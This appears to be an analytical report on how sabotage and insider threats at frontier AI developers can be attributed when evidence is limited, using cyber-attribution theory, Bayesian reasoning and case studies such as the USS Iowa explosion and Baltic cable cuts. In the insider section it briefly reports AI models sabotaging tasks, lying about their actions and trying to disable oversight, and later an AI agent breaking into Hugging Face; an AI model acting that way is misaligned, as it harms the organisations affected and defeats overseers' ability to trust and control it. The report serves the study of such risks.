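# Attributing sabotage and insider threats at frontier AI developers when forensic evidence is limited or contested

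## What attribution means and what counts as evidence

Attribution means finding out whether a harmful event was deliberate, how it happened, who carried it out and who directed them. Police do it after a fire, intelligence agencies after a pipeline explosion, and security teams after a break-in to a computer network. This report covers attribution inside frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), when investigators cannot examine the scene or have to rely on records and witnesses they have reason to doubt. The scene here means any place where the act left traces, including machines and records as well as rooms.

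Much of the theory of attribution comes from computer security, where the attacker may never have been on site. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and that the degree varies with the question.

### Four questions

Attribution involves establishing whether the event was deliberate, how it happened, who carried it out, and who, if anyone, directed them. People treat these as one question, partly because the phrase "who did it" covers both the person who carried out the act and the person who directed it, and implies that the act was deliberate.

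*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) makes most of the same distinctions. It separates malicious failures from accidental ones, then distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. An engineer trying to stop an attack in progress needs to identify the machine, a prosecutor needs to identify the person, and a government considering sanctions needs to identify whoever gave the order.

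Suppose a small laboratory keeps ten years of measurements on one server. One night, a script overwrites every file with random characters, does the same to both backups, and then deletes the list of recent sign-ins. No disk failure behaves like that, so the laboratory can be nearly certain that the destruction was deliberate. The method is also clear, because the script is still on the server and ran under the administrators' account. But six people share the password to that account, and one of them lost a laptop the week before, so the attacker could be any of the six or whoever found the laptop.

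Investigators can also identify who directed an operation before they identify the people who carried it out. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant attributed a long spying campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which the Chinese government denied. As Lin recounts, Mandiant relied on network addresses in Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and a choice of victims that matched China's industrial priorities. It claimed high confidence about who directed the campaign, although it had only online personas for several of the hackers and was not certain of their real names. Mandiant acknowledged one rival explanation, that a secret, well-funded group of mainland Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. That explanation is so contrived that stating it probably strengthened Mandiant's case.

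Direction also comes in degrees. Lin uses a scale from Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, in which a state may prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or conduct it with its own forces. Forensic work can help show where a case falls on this scale, but the level at which the state becomes responsible is a political and legal choice.

Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as an inquiry moves from technical questions to political ones. One reason is that each conclusion depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that an event was deliberate, 70 per cent sure that a particular employee did it if it was deliberate, and 50 per cent sure that a foreign service was behind her if she did it. The probability that all three claims are true is then about 32 per cent.

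### Insiders, sabotage and AI agents

An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. An outsider who signs in with a stolen password is not an insider, but will look exactly like one for a while. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition of insider threat, which includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly" and so covers a careless administrator. Sabotage is narrower, because it means deliberately damaging or corrupting an organisation's work or systems. Theft and spying are different acts, since copying a file leaves the original intact, though someone who steals or spies may also commit sabotage.

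A log is a machine's time-stamped record of events such as logins, commands and file changes. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks, that produces or improves an AI model. During the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state. Engineers can repeat the run from these copies, and an investigator can sometimes use them to work out when things went wrong. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools to open files, run commands and read the results. Its transcript is the record of its reasoning, actions and tool results during one run.

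Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model with authorised access is itself an insider. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, lied about what they did and tried to disable oversight. Most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person", so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues concede that models may not behave in ordinary use as they do in adversarial tests. They also call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That is too strong for attribution, because an investigator with the right access can run the same model again in the same situation and see whether it does the same thing, which nobody can do with an employee. Intent is harder to establish for a model than for a person, because there is no agreed account of what it would mean for a model to intend harm. An agent may also act under a person's direction or with nobody directing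 it.

### Kinds of evidence, and how each misleads

Physical traces are objects and marks such as a hidden device, a cut cable or residue on metal. They establish contact only if nobody has since moved, cleaned or swapped them. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, a record of who has held each item since it was collected. Contact can also be innocent, so a technician's fingerprints on a server she services every week are not evidence of tampering.

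Digital traces often fail to link a machine's activity to a person. A log entry ties an action to an account or a network address, which Lin compares to tracing a car that has killed a pedestrian, since the owner may not have been driving. Someone with a stolen password can act through another person's account. Requiring a second check, such as a physical token, strengthens the link between account and person but doesn't make it certain. Even a trait as individual as typing rhythm helps identify someone only if investigators already have a sample of that person's typing. Without one, they can learn only that the same unknown person was behind both incidents.

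An attacker can also plant digital traces. Doing so to make someone else appear responsible is called a false flag. The planted traces could include a keyboard setting, a phrase in a foreign language or activity that fits the working day in another time zone. Lin quotes a sceptic, Caloyannides, who concludes that computer forensics cannot show who put the data where investigators found it and so "can be evidence of nothing". Lin sees only a grain of truth in this, because an intruder who could cover every track often doesn't. Lin seems right, because although one clue is easy to fake, it is much harder to fake a set of clues that agree across several companies' records.

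Intercepted communications record what people say when they believe no outsider is listening. But most intercepts are fragments, and people boast, joke and repeat rumours. Those who suspect a tap may also tailor what they say to the listener. In a case invented by Lin, a man asks in a private online forum about security at a military computer facility eight days before an attack on it. His question is weak evidence by itself but damning when combined with other clues. Outsiders usually have to trust an agency's summary of an intercept, because publishing the intercept itself would reveal how the agency listens.

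Human sources, such as informants and spies, can report things that no machine recorded, most importantly an order to carry out the sabotage. But they may lie or exaggerate to get money, revenge or a visa, or to seem important. They are also often repeating what somebody else told them, so three reports that agree may all come from one person. Eyewitnesses are more often honestly mistaken. What they hear afterwards from colleagues or the news can become part of their memory, and even a confident witness can be wrong about a face, a time or the sequence of events.

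Behaviour and motive are more useful for explaining a known culprit's actions than for identifying the culprit. Style can help with identification. The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 left a screen with a group name and logos on the infected machines, and Lin, following the US Justice Department official John Carlin, likens this to killers who arrange a crime scene and so give investigators more to work with. Motive does little to narrow the search, because a company of a few thousand people will contain plenty with a grievance, a debt or an offer from a rival. Once suspicion has settled on someone, late hours and a wiped phone also start to look like preparation.

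Lin concludes that attributing an act to a person or a sponsor takes more than one source, and that many sources together are sometimes enough. He adds that early judgements generally deserve less confidence than later ones, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide on the first day.

### Standards of proof and levels of confidence

How strong the evidence must be depends on how the conclusion will be used, and a standard of proof sets that strength in advance. The lowest of the three common standards, reasonable grounds, is met when the known facts would lead a sensible person to suspect or believe the claim. Police need something similar to make an arrest, and United Nations fact-finding missions often use this standard in their reports. The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not and applies to most civil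 claims. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on this standard, but commentators who do tend to say at least 90 or 95 per cent. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without meeting any of these standards.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ties words to probabilities. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Someone judged the "likely" culprit would therefore lose a civil case but should be acquitted in a criminal one.

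Confidence is separate from likelihood. It depends on the number and quality of sources, the soundness of the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the topic. An agency might judge it very likely that a foreign state ordered an attack but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence to avoid confusion, since "high confidence" sounds like "high probability" to nearly everyone. But it does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and the agencies have applied different criteria. It also does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, so its scale is not a guide to interpreting a criminal complaint.

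### Updating on a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move an opinion. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and they should start from the base rate, which is how common such events are in general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

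Suppose a training run's checkpoints turn out to be corrupt, and one such failure in ten is sabotage (the numbers here are invented). The prior odds of sabotage are 1 to 9. Investigators then find a gap in the logs from that night. If such gaps occur in 45 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of accidents, the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying 1/9 by 9 gives even odds, so the probability of sabotage is 50 per cent. Many people, told that the gap is nine times more probable under sabotage, would wrongly put the probability of sabotage at 90 per cent.

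A second item of evidence with a ratio of 9 would bring the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, if the two items are independent. A missing log and a missing backup of the same log count as roughly one item. To reach 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, from the same starting point, the evidence would need a combined ratio of 171.

Some evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of who was responsible. If every engineer on a team could reach the checkpoints, having access doesn't make any one of them a more likely culprit than the others, however incriminating it sounds. When the whole workforce is under suspicion, the prior odds for any one person are far below 1 to 9.

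The formula's weak point is its inputs, because nobody has counts of how often log gaps accompany sabotage at AI developers. Two honest investigators might start from the same prior odds, put the ratio at 3 and 30, and end at probabilities of 25 and 77 per cent. They can't use the formula to settle who is right, but they can use it to see that they disagree only about the ratio.

### Why an AI developer is a hard setting

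Rid and Buchanan begin from the ordinary criminal case, in which officers secure the scene and interview witnesses, specialists examine the evidence, and a jury hears the findings. At an AI developer, most of these jobs fall first to the company. Its own staff collect the logs and interview colleagues, some of whom hold shares that would lose value in a scandal. The suspects are also its employees, or AI agents it built. The company has a stake in the answer too, since a foreign spy is less embarrassing than a careless configuration. The police may arrive after the company has reached its own conclusion. In one such case, reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI says it used its models to trace a hidden recorder to an employee, who has been charged but not tried.

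The company also decides what outsiders see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. They had six days on the premises, and earlier incidents were outside their scope, according to METR (2026), the research organisation that employed two of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a proper inquiry would need, including the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. A company can have decent reasons to refuse any of these. Transcripts and training data contain trade secrets, and each additional person given access could leak them.

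People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with a suspicion. Some think nobody should name a culprit until people with no stake in the answer have been able to test the evidence. Others think circumstantial evidence and intelligence together can justify naming a culprit even when no outsider can examine the scene. Still others think an organisation should first limit the harm, for instance by cutting off access and restoring clean copies, and identify the culprit later.

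## The case for naming no one until outsiders can test the evidence

The strictest of these views holds that outsiders must test the evidence before anyone is accused, for two reasons. Accusers whom nobody can check tend to settle on a culprit who suits them, even when they act in good faith. A wrong accusation is also hard to undo, because the accused loses a job or reputation immediately, while any correction comes months or years later and reaches fewer people. Waiting has drawbacks too, but investigators who wait can still name someone later.

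### Eichensehr's rule for accusing governments

Eichensehr (2020), a law professor, makes the fullest legal case for this view in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, which covers governments that accuse other governments of hacking. She argues that a state may identify its attacker and keep quiet, a choice that is partly political. But if it publicly accuses another state, international law should require it to release enough evidence for others to crosscheck the claim. Other investigators might repeat the analysis or combine the released evidence with their own. She sets the required strength of evidence at about the balance of probabilities, provided outsiders can verify it. This minimum applies even to a government that plans no response beyond the accusation, and graver charges or heavier responses would need more.

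Her model is Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, because Mandiant published technical appendices that other firms could use. She also approves of how the security firm CrowdStrike handled the hack of the Democratic National Committee. Several other firms confirmed CrowdStrike's conclusion by analysing samples of the malware and building on network addresses that CrowdStrike had provided. The FBI did worse in 2014, when it blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures in a press release with little evidence. After security specialists openly doubted the claim, the FBI published slightly more evidence, including the fact that the hackers had mistakenly exposed network addresses that only North Korea used. The FBI may well have been right from the start, but outsiders could not tell from the press release.

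Eichensehr calls an accusation without evidence a "trust us" attribution, and she gives a hypothetical example of the harm it can do. The power fails in a city in State A, which blames a cyberattack by State B. The charge is false, but State B can't refute it because State A has given no evidence. State A then argues that states evidently treat power grids as fair targets, and attacks one itself. Such accusations also tend to persuade only allies. In 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia that its allies had attributed to Russia, while admitting that it did not have the primary forensic evidence. A government outside the alliance would have had little reason to accept the attribution without that evidence.

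Governments often answer that publishing evidence would expose their sources. Eichensehr accepts that this will sometimes force them to keep quiet, but points out that private firms have published detailed attributions without using government secrets. She adds in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that attributions from outside government are often faster and more detailed than official ones. Her rule might reduce the number of accusations, but she would consider that a gain if the accusations it prevented were unfounded. In *Cyberattacks*, Aravindakshan (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the victim's interests, because a state that wants reparations will have to prove the attribution legally, and publicly shaming the attacker doesn't do that.

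States have not accepted the rule. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre for cyber defence research, lists eleven states that deny any legal duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. Eichensehr agrees with them about the present law, at least for attacks that fall short of an armed attack, but wants to change it.

Her rule is looser than the strict view and would let a government publish its evidence and its accusation on the same day, before anyone else has finished checking. She would also let prosecutors charge an individual hacker without meeting her standard, provided they name no state, because she wants an accurate record of how states behave. Applying her rule to an employee therefore has to be justified differently, by the harm to the person accused. A falsely accused government has diplomats and time to respond, but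 Clayton Hartwig, a sailor whom the US Navy accused of causing an explosion that killed 47 people, had died in it and could not answer the charge.

### The explosion on the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant exploded in the centre gun of Turret 2 on the battleship USS Iowa during a gunnery exercise north-east of Puerto Rico. The crew had pushed the bags into the barrel behind a shell, and the breech was still open. The explosion killed 47 sailors, including everyone who could have described what happened at the gun.

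Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, who had once commanded a sister ship, came aboard the next day to begin the Navy's inquiry while crews were still clearing the turret. According to *The USS Iowa Tragedy*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's account of the case, nobody had accurately recorded or photographed where the bodies lay before removing them, and crews had already thrown much of the damaged material overboard without recording what it was. Official and unofficial accounts still differ about where searchers found the body of Hartwig, the centre gun's captain.

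Milligan found many problems in the turret. Qualified sailors filled only 13 of the 51 positions that required them. The gun held powder from the 1940s, in bags whose labels warned against using it with shells of that weight. The rammer, a mechanical arm that pushes the bags into the barrel, had gone 21 inches too far. But he concluded that none of these problems had set off the powder. A naval officer who reviewed the investigation in May 1990 for Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's magazine, reported that the technical team had carried out more than 20,000 tests and analyses. The team held a lighter to some powder bags and dropped others from a 100-foot tower, and found no accidental cause. Milligan reasoned that if the explosion was not an accident, somebody must have caused it on purpose.

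Suspicion turned to Hartwig after his family mentioned a life insurance policy that paid double for an accidental death and named a shipmate as beneficiary. Milligan's report left out that Hartwig had bought the policy more than two years earlier. Naval investigators also learned that he owned publications with instructions for making explosives and had reportedly talked about dying, though his family and some friends disputed parts of this account. Officers had assigned him to the gun only the night before the explosion because they were worried about the rest of the crew's inexperience. The late assignment counts against the theory that he had planned the explosion long in advance.

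Navy sources told reporters that Hartwig had killed himself over a failed affair with the shipmate, but investigators found no evidence of one. One sailor implicated Hartwig under intense questioning and took it back when asked to sign the statement, yet officials kept citing it in hearings without mentioning the retraction. On 31 August 1989 Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, endorsed the conclusion that someone had placed a detonating device between the bags and that, on the preponderance of the evidence, it was most likely Hartwig. The Navy announced this a week later and also declared the battleships safe to operate.

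Supporters of the strict view warn about this pattern. Blaming a saboteur was less damaging to the Navy than blaming old powder and an untrained crew, and some of the press accused it of using a dead man as a scapegoat. The warning doesn't depend on Milligan being dishonest. He said he had come aboard expecting an accident and moved towards his conclusion reluctantly. But he had to rely on the Navy for most of his tests and all of his witnesses, and the man he named could not reply.

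### The equivocal death analysis

A death is equivocal when the facts leave open whether it was an accident, a suicide or a murder. In an equivocal death analysis, investigators try to settle the question by reconstructing the dead person's state of mind from documents and interviews with people who knew them. The FBI analyzed Hartwig's death this way, using material that naval investigators had gathered, and concluded that he had killed himself. Poythress, Otto and colleagues (1993), in *APA's Expert Panel in the Congressional Review of the USS Iowa Incident*, describe this analysis as the main support for the Navy's conclusion.

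The House Armed Services Committee sought outside opinions while reviewing the case, and the American Psychological Association organised a panel of 12 psychologists to review the FBI's work. *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel* (Otto, Poythress and colleagues, 1993) then analysed the reports of 14 experts who had advised the committee and found that 11 were critical of the Navy's and the FBI's conclusions. The experts differed considerably in their own judgements of Hartwig and agreed only on broad categories.

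Otto and colleagues concluded that nobody had established the reliability or validity of such reconstructions. They are reliable if different analysts tend to reach the same answer from the same file, which the panel's disagreements give reason to doubt. They are valid if those answers tend to be right, which is hard to measure when the one person who knows is dead. The vote of 11 to 3 therefore removed most of the weight from the evidence against Hartwig, though it did not prove him innocent.

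In March 1990, the House committee's investigations subcommittee called the case against Hartwig "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Suspicion can outlast a failed accusation, and the same report conceded that, by the looser standards of history, there would always be a case to make against him.

### How Sandia retested the physical evidence

The Navy still had physical evidence, which it first attributed to an electronic timer. The FBI's laboratory rejected that theory and attributed the traces to Break-Free, a solvent that crews had used to loosen the shell from the barrel. Trost called this result "inconclusive", and the Navy then proposed a chemical device made of steel wool, brake fluid in a glass tube and calcium hypochlorite, a chlorine compound. The rammer would crush the tube, and the chemicals would ignite about half a minute later. Proceedings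 reported that the Navy had found traces of all three ingredients in a groove on the Iowa's shell. The Navy then built such a device, used it to fire a test gun and found the same traces.

At the request of members of Congress, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, asked Sandia National Laboratories to examine this work. Sandia's final report, in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), relies heavily on a comparison with the shells from the turret's left and right guns, which had not exploded. The Navy had not made this comparison, and had lost track of those shells until November 1990. Both shells carried the same steel wool and the same traces of calcium and chlorine, as did grooves on the centre shell that a seal had protected from the blast. The brake-fluid chemicals were also ingredients of Break-Free.

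The steel wool had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it turned up whether or not a gun had exploded. The Navy had not documented that a plastic fragment, supposedly from the device's wrapping, came from the groove in the shell. Its analysts had also stressed a single fibre with an unusually high level of calcium, but Sandia could not test that fibre or find another like it.

Sandia then found a way for the powder to explode by accident. Each bag had a few loose pellets laid on their sides at the front to bring it up to weight. If the rammer drove the bags hard against the shell, a thin layer of these pellets could break, and hot fragments could ignite the black powder in the next bag. The Navy's ramming tests had missed this, partly because they used bags filled mostly with wooden pellets. On 24 May 1990, in the eighteenth of a series of drop tests with real powder, the bags exploded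 and destroyed the apparatus. The Navy halted all firing of its 16-inch guns in response, according to GAO's *Battleships*. Some Navy experts objected that dropping bags did not reproduce ramming, but later trials in a full-scale simulator also produced explosions.

Sandia's estimates help explain why the Navy's long run of safe tests meant less than it seemed to. Sandia estimated that about one in six loads of five bags from the Iowa's powder would contain a sensitive bag, and that ramming such a load at high speed would set it off about one time in eleven. A load picked at random and rammed at high speed would therefore explode about one time in seventy, or as often as one in sixteen given the statistical uncertainty. At the one-in-seventy rate, fifty such tests would have roughly an even chance of producing no explosion.

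One in seventy is the chance of an explosion if the rammer moved at high speed, not the probability that the Iowa explosion was an accident. It has to be compared with the chance that a sailor would build a bomb and kill himself and his crewmates, which was also very low before any evidence came in. Sandia called a high-speed ram a possible cause, but could not establish why the rammer had gone too far or how fast it had moved. It was firmer about the chemical device, and found no explicit physical evidence that there had been one.

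In October 1991, just over two years after accusing Hartwig at a press conference, the Navy withdrew the accusation. Admiral Frank Kelso, Trost's successor, announced that the Navy could not determine the cause and had no proof that anyone had acted deliberately, and he expressed regret to Hartwig's family. He did not accept Sandia's explanation and maintained that no plausible accidental cause had been established.

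The reviewer in Proceedings, who thought the Navy's finding sound, suggested in hindsight that Milligan could have called the explosion deliberate without naming anyone. That would have spared Hartwig only a little, since only four men had crewed the centre gun. It would also have left the ships' powder as dangerous as before. The Navy redesigned the bags to remove the loose layer only after outsiders had reopened the question. An AI company that blames an engineer for a corrupted training run could leave a similar hazard in place, because its staff would have less reason to look for a software fault that might corrupt the next run.

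The Iowa case is evidence that outsiders can find errors that a large, well-funded internal inquiry has missed, provided someone has kept the material for them to examine. But a single wrong accusation isn't enough to estimate how often unchecked accusations are wrong.

### The Yi Peng 3 and the Baltic cables

In November 2024, the difficulty was getting access to a ship. On the 17th and 18th, something severed two data cables in the Baltic Sea, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Sweden and Lithuania. Tracking data put the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese-flagged cargo ship, near the cables at the time. It then anchored in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, outside either country's territorial waters. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for the ship to move into Swedish waters, but it stayed where it was. According to TRT World's *Baltic Sea cables 'sabotage'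 narrows down to Chinese ship*, he said the request was a step towards finding out what had happened, not an accusation.

After about a month, China sent its own investigators and let representatives of Sweden, Finland, Germany and Denmark come aboard. China kept jurisdiction over the ship. Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025) reports that China barred the visitors from conducting a criminal investigation or recording interviews. Andersson, Jerdén and von Sydow (2025) write in a commentary for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs that Swedish police could watch but not investigate. Lloyd's List reported that bad weather forced the visitors to rush some of their work. The ship left the area in late December.

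The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's report, published in April 2025, established that the ship had dragged its port anchor along the seabed for a day and a half, over 180 nautical miles. It could not determine whether the act was deliberate. According to The Record, the authority saw problems with both explanations. A crew that released the anchor on purpose while under way would have put the ship and themselves at risk. If the anchor had come loose by accident, the investigators would have expected damage to the chain box and the windlass, the machine that hauls up the chain, but they found none. One expert told Lloyd's List it was "highly implausible" that nobody aboard had noticed the anchor dragging for so long.

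Jonas Bäckstrand, who chaired the investigation, said that much pointed to an accident, but added that anyone causing the damage on purpose would try to limit the chance of discovery (Maritime Danmark, *Ingen beviser mod Yi Peng 3*). If a competent saboteur would make the damage look accidental, that appearance does little to show whether it was an accident or sabotage. Better evidence would probably have had to come from inside the ship, such as from its recorders or separate interviews with the crew.

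Two other Baltic cases suggest how much access matters. In January 2025 Sweden seized the Vezhen, a Maltese-flagged ship, on suspicion of sabotaging a cable to Latvia. Investigators questioned people, examined the scene, seized items, and analysed the ship's data recorder and video of the anchor dropping from its bracket. The Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) gives their conclusion that the damage was accidental. Finland seized another ship, the Fitburg, on the last day of 2025, and in June 2026 its police referred four suspects to prosecutors, who had yet to decide on charges, according to MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026). Seizing the ships allowed investigators to clear one crew of sabotage and pursue a criminal case against suspects in the other incident. The Swedish investigators were also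 lucky to have the video, since few ships will have filmed the anchor falling.

### Does the rule reward whoever closes the scene?

The Yi Peng 3 case is also the best argument against the strict view. If nobody may name a culprit until outsiders can test the evidence, a guilty party can escape blame by keeping them out or destroying the evidence. A state can refuse to let police board a ship, and an employee who has corrupted a model can wipe the logs. One way to remove the incentive to obstruct is to allow more freedom to draw inferences against a state that controlled the scene, as the International Court of Justice did in the Corfu Channel case.

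How far the objection applies depends on who controls the evidence. In the Iowa case, the Navy controlled it and also made the accusation. Under a strict rule, its failure to record the turret would have counted against that accusation, so it would have had a reason to photograph the bodies and keep the debris. An AI company that accuses an employee is usually in the same position, because it holds the logs. The rule gives it a reason to preserve them and to let outsiders copy them before it announces anything. This wouldn't require publishing trade secrets, since a few independent examiners could repeat the analysis under a confidentiality agreement.

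The objection is much stronger when the party with the records is itself under suspicion. A company might not want anyone to learn whether its own negligence let an AI agent loose, and it can set the terms of outside access, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that ended the inquiry whenever outsiders couldn't test the evidence would benefit such a company.

Supporters of the strict view can reply that "undetermined" is a finding, which investigators can publish with their reasons. Investigators can list what they asked to see, who refused and what remains possible, and state the facts they have established. The Swedish authority did much of this. The public now knows that the Yi Peng 3's anchor dragged across the seabed for a day and a half and that China limited the inquiry, even though no one has shown that the crew meant to cut the cables. A company could likewise announce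 that someone used a particular account to corrupt a model, that the logs for the critical hour are missing and that six people had the password, without accusing any of them.

Publishing a refusal answers part of the objection, because it reduces the obstructive party's credibility somewhat and lets readers draw their own inferences. But the public may read "undetermined" as "innocent". *Sweden says no proof Chinese ship meant to damage cables* (Jones, 2025) reported the Swedish finding accurately, yet a reader who saw only the headline could easily take it for an acquittal. Andersson and colleagues, meanwhile, thought several factors suggested sabotage, though they did not rule out an accident. A party that cares little about its reputation, or would lose more from the truth than from suspicion, will still do better by keeping investigators out.

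## The case for naming a culprit on circumstantial evidence and intelligence

People who would name a culprit without examining the scene start from this incentive to obstruct. They also think access to it matters less than it seems, because an operation leaves traces in many places and the culprit rarely controls them all. A saboteur who wipes a server can't also wipe a telephone company's records or a colleague's memory. When several traces from separate places fit one suspect and nobody else, they are very unlikely to all be misleading in the same direction. Courts sometimes convict people of murder on this basis without a confession or a body.

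### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the strait between Corfu and Albania, along a route the Royal Navy had already swept for mines. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine, and the Volage struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines on the same route, inside Albanian waters. Albania denied laying them or knowing about them.

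In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Albania had laid the mines itself, had colluded with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or had at least known they were there. The judges spent little time on the first claim. Britain offered almost no evidence for it, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats.

Britain's claim of collusion relied mainly on the testimony of Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer. He said he had seen crews load mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at Sibenik, and that the ships had left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The court sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check his account. It did not decide whether he was honest, because his evidence was insufficient either way. He had not seen anyone lay mines off Albania, and the judges treated what others had told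 him as mere allegation. Britain also argued that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with mines of this type, and that it had signed a treaty of friendship with Albania that July. The judges found the claim about the mines unproven and did not consider the treaty evidence of a crime. They said a charge this grave needed more certainty than Britain had provided.

Britain succeeded on its claim that Albania had known about the mines. The judges would not presume this knowledge just because the mines were in Albanian waters, and they left the burden of proof on Britain. But a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for the victim to obtain, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". They did not lower the standard of proof, and the inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable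 doubt".

One set of inferences came from Albania's behaviour. Its forces watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. After the explosions, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British minesweeping but never complained that somebody had mined its waters. It opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission immediately.

The other set concerned what lookouts could have seen. The court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, passing within about 500 metres of the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, they had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past the lookout post at St George's Monastery. Observers there heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

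Albania therefore had a duty to warn the British ships. Its lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the Saumarez was hit, but nobody warned them. By eleven votes to five, the court held Albania responsible for the explosions, while stating that the minelayers remained unknown. It could do so because Albania's responsibility depended on what it knew and failed to do, not on who had laid the mines.

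Judge Zoričić, who dissented, thought the inferences were too weak. Albania's new government had no experience of diplomacy, so its odd behaviour after the explosions might mean little. The experts had assumed normal weather and a normal lookout, but nobody knew on which night the mines had been laid. And lookouts who saw the ships pass might not have realised they were laying mines. These are good objections, and it is debatable whether the evidence excluded reasonable doubt. A legal commentary from the same year, *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the court had in practice shifted the burden of proof to Albania.

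The court was also less willing to draw inferences against Britain, and drew none when Britain refused to hand over its ships' orders on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges rejected Britain's argument that it had to secure the mines before they disappeared. They ruled unanimously that the November minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty, but still relied on what the sweep had found.

At an AI developer, this reasoning would help outsiders more than the company. Suppose an AI agent has attacked another firm, and outsiders want to know whether managers knew it was out of control. The company holds all the records, so outsiders could fairly rely on indirect evidence, such as alerts that staff were on duty to read and the lack of any inquiry afterwards. Zoričić's point about the lookouts would still apply, since people often see an alert without understanding it. A company that accuses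 an engineer could not rely on indirect evidence as freely, because the company, not the engineer, controls the scene.

### How Rid and Buchanan build an attribution

Intelligence agencies and security firms face a similar problem when the attacker's computers are in a country that won't cooperate. Rid and Buchanan interviewed many of the people who attribute such attacks, and organised the process into a model with three layers of questions and a final stage of communication.

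The technical layer concerns how the attack worked. Investigators look at how the attackers got in, what they searched for, which servers they rented, whether their code resembles earlier code and what hours they worked. One group of hackers, whom the United States accused of working for the Chinese army, switched off parts of their system at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Mistakes are more reliable evidence than working hours, which are easy to fake. For example, the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had also used in a post containing his real email address.

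In the operational layer, analysts combine the technical findings with other information and develop competing explanations. They ask what the attackers needed to know and how they could have prepared. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, required detailed knowledge of those particular machines, and probably some of the machines for testing. Few governments could have met those requirements, so investigators could rule out nearly everyone without access to any suspect. Rid and Buchanan also advise giving more weight to the possibility of an insider when an attack required hard-to-obtain proprietary knowledge. Much sabotage of an AI model would require such knowledge.

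In the strategic layer, senior officials ask who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan want them to challenge the analysts' work, and in serious cases to have a separate team repeat it. The process can also start at this layer, as when a political crisis leads analysts to look for an intrusion that no software has detected.

The range of sources matters most for the strategic questions, because malicious code rarely reveals a motive. Rid and Buchanan call this range the aperture. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against American government agencies and universities that came to light in 1998. Military investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepts and human sources. They also checked old aerial images for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. Together, this evidence let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with what Rid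 and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

Communication belongs in the model because publishing an attribution can improve it. Several firms analysed different parts of Stuxnet and built on each other's reports. The attackers' response can also be informative. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, shut it down within an hour of the security firm Kaspersky exposing it, which is some evidence of a disciplined organisation.

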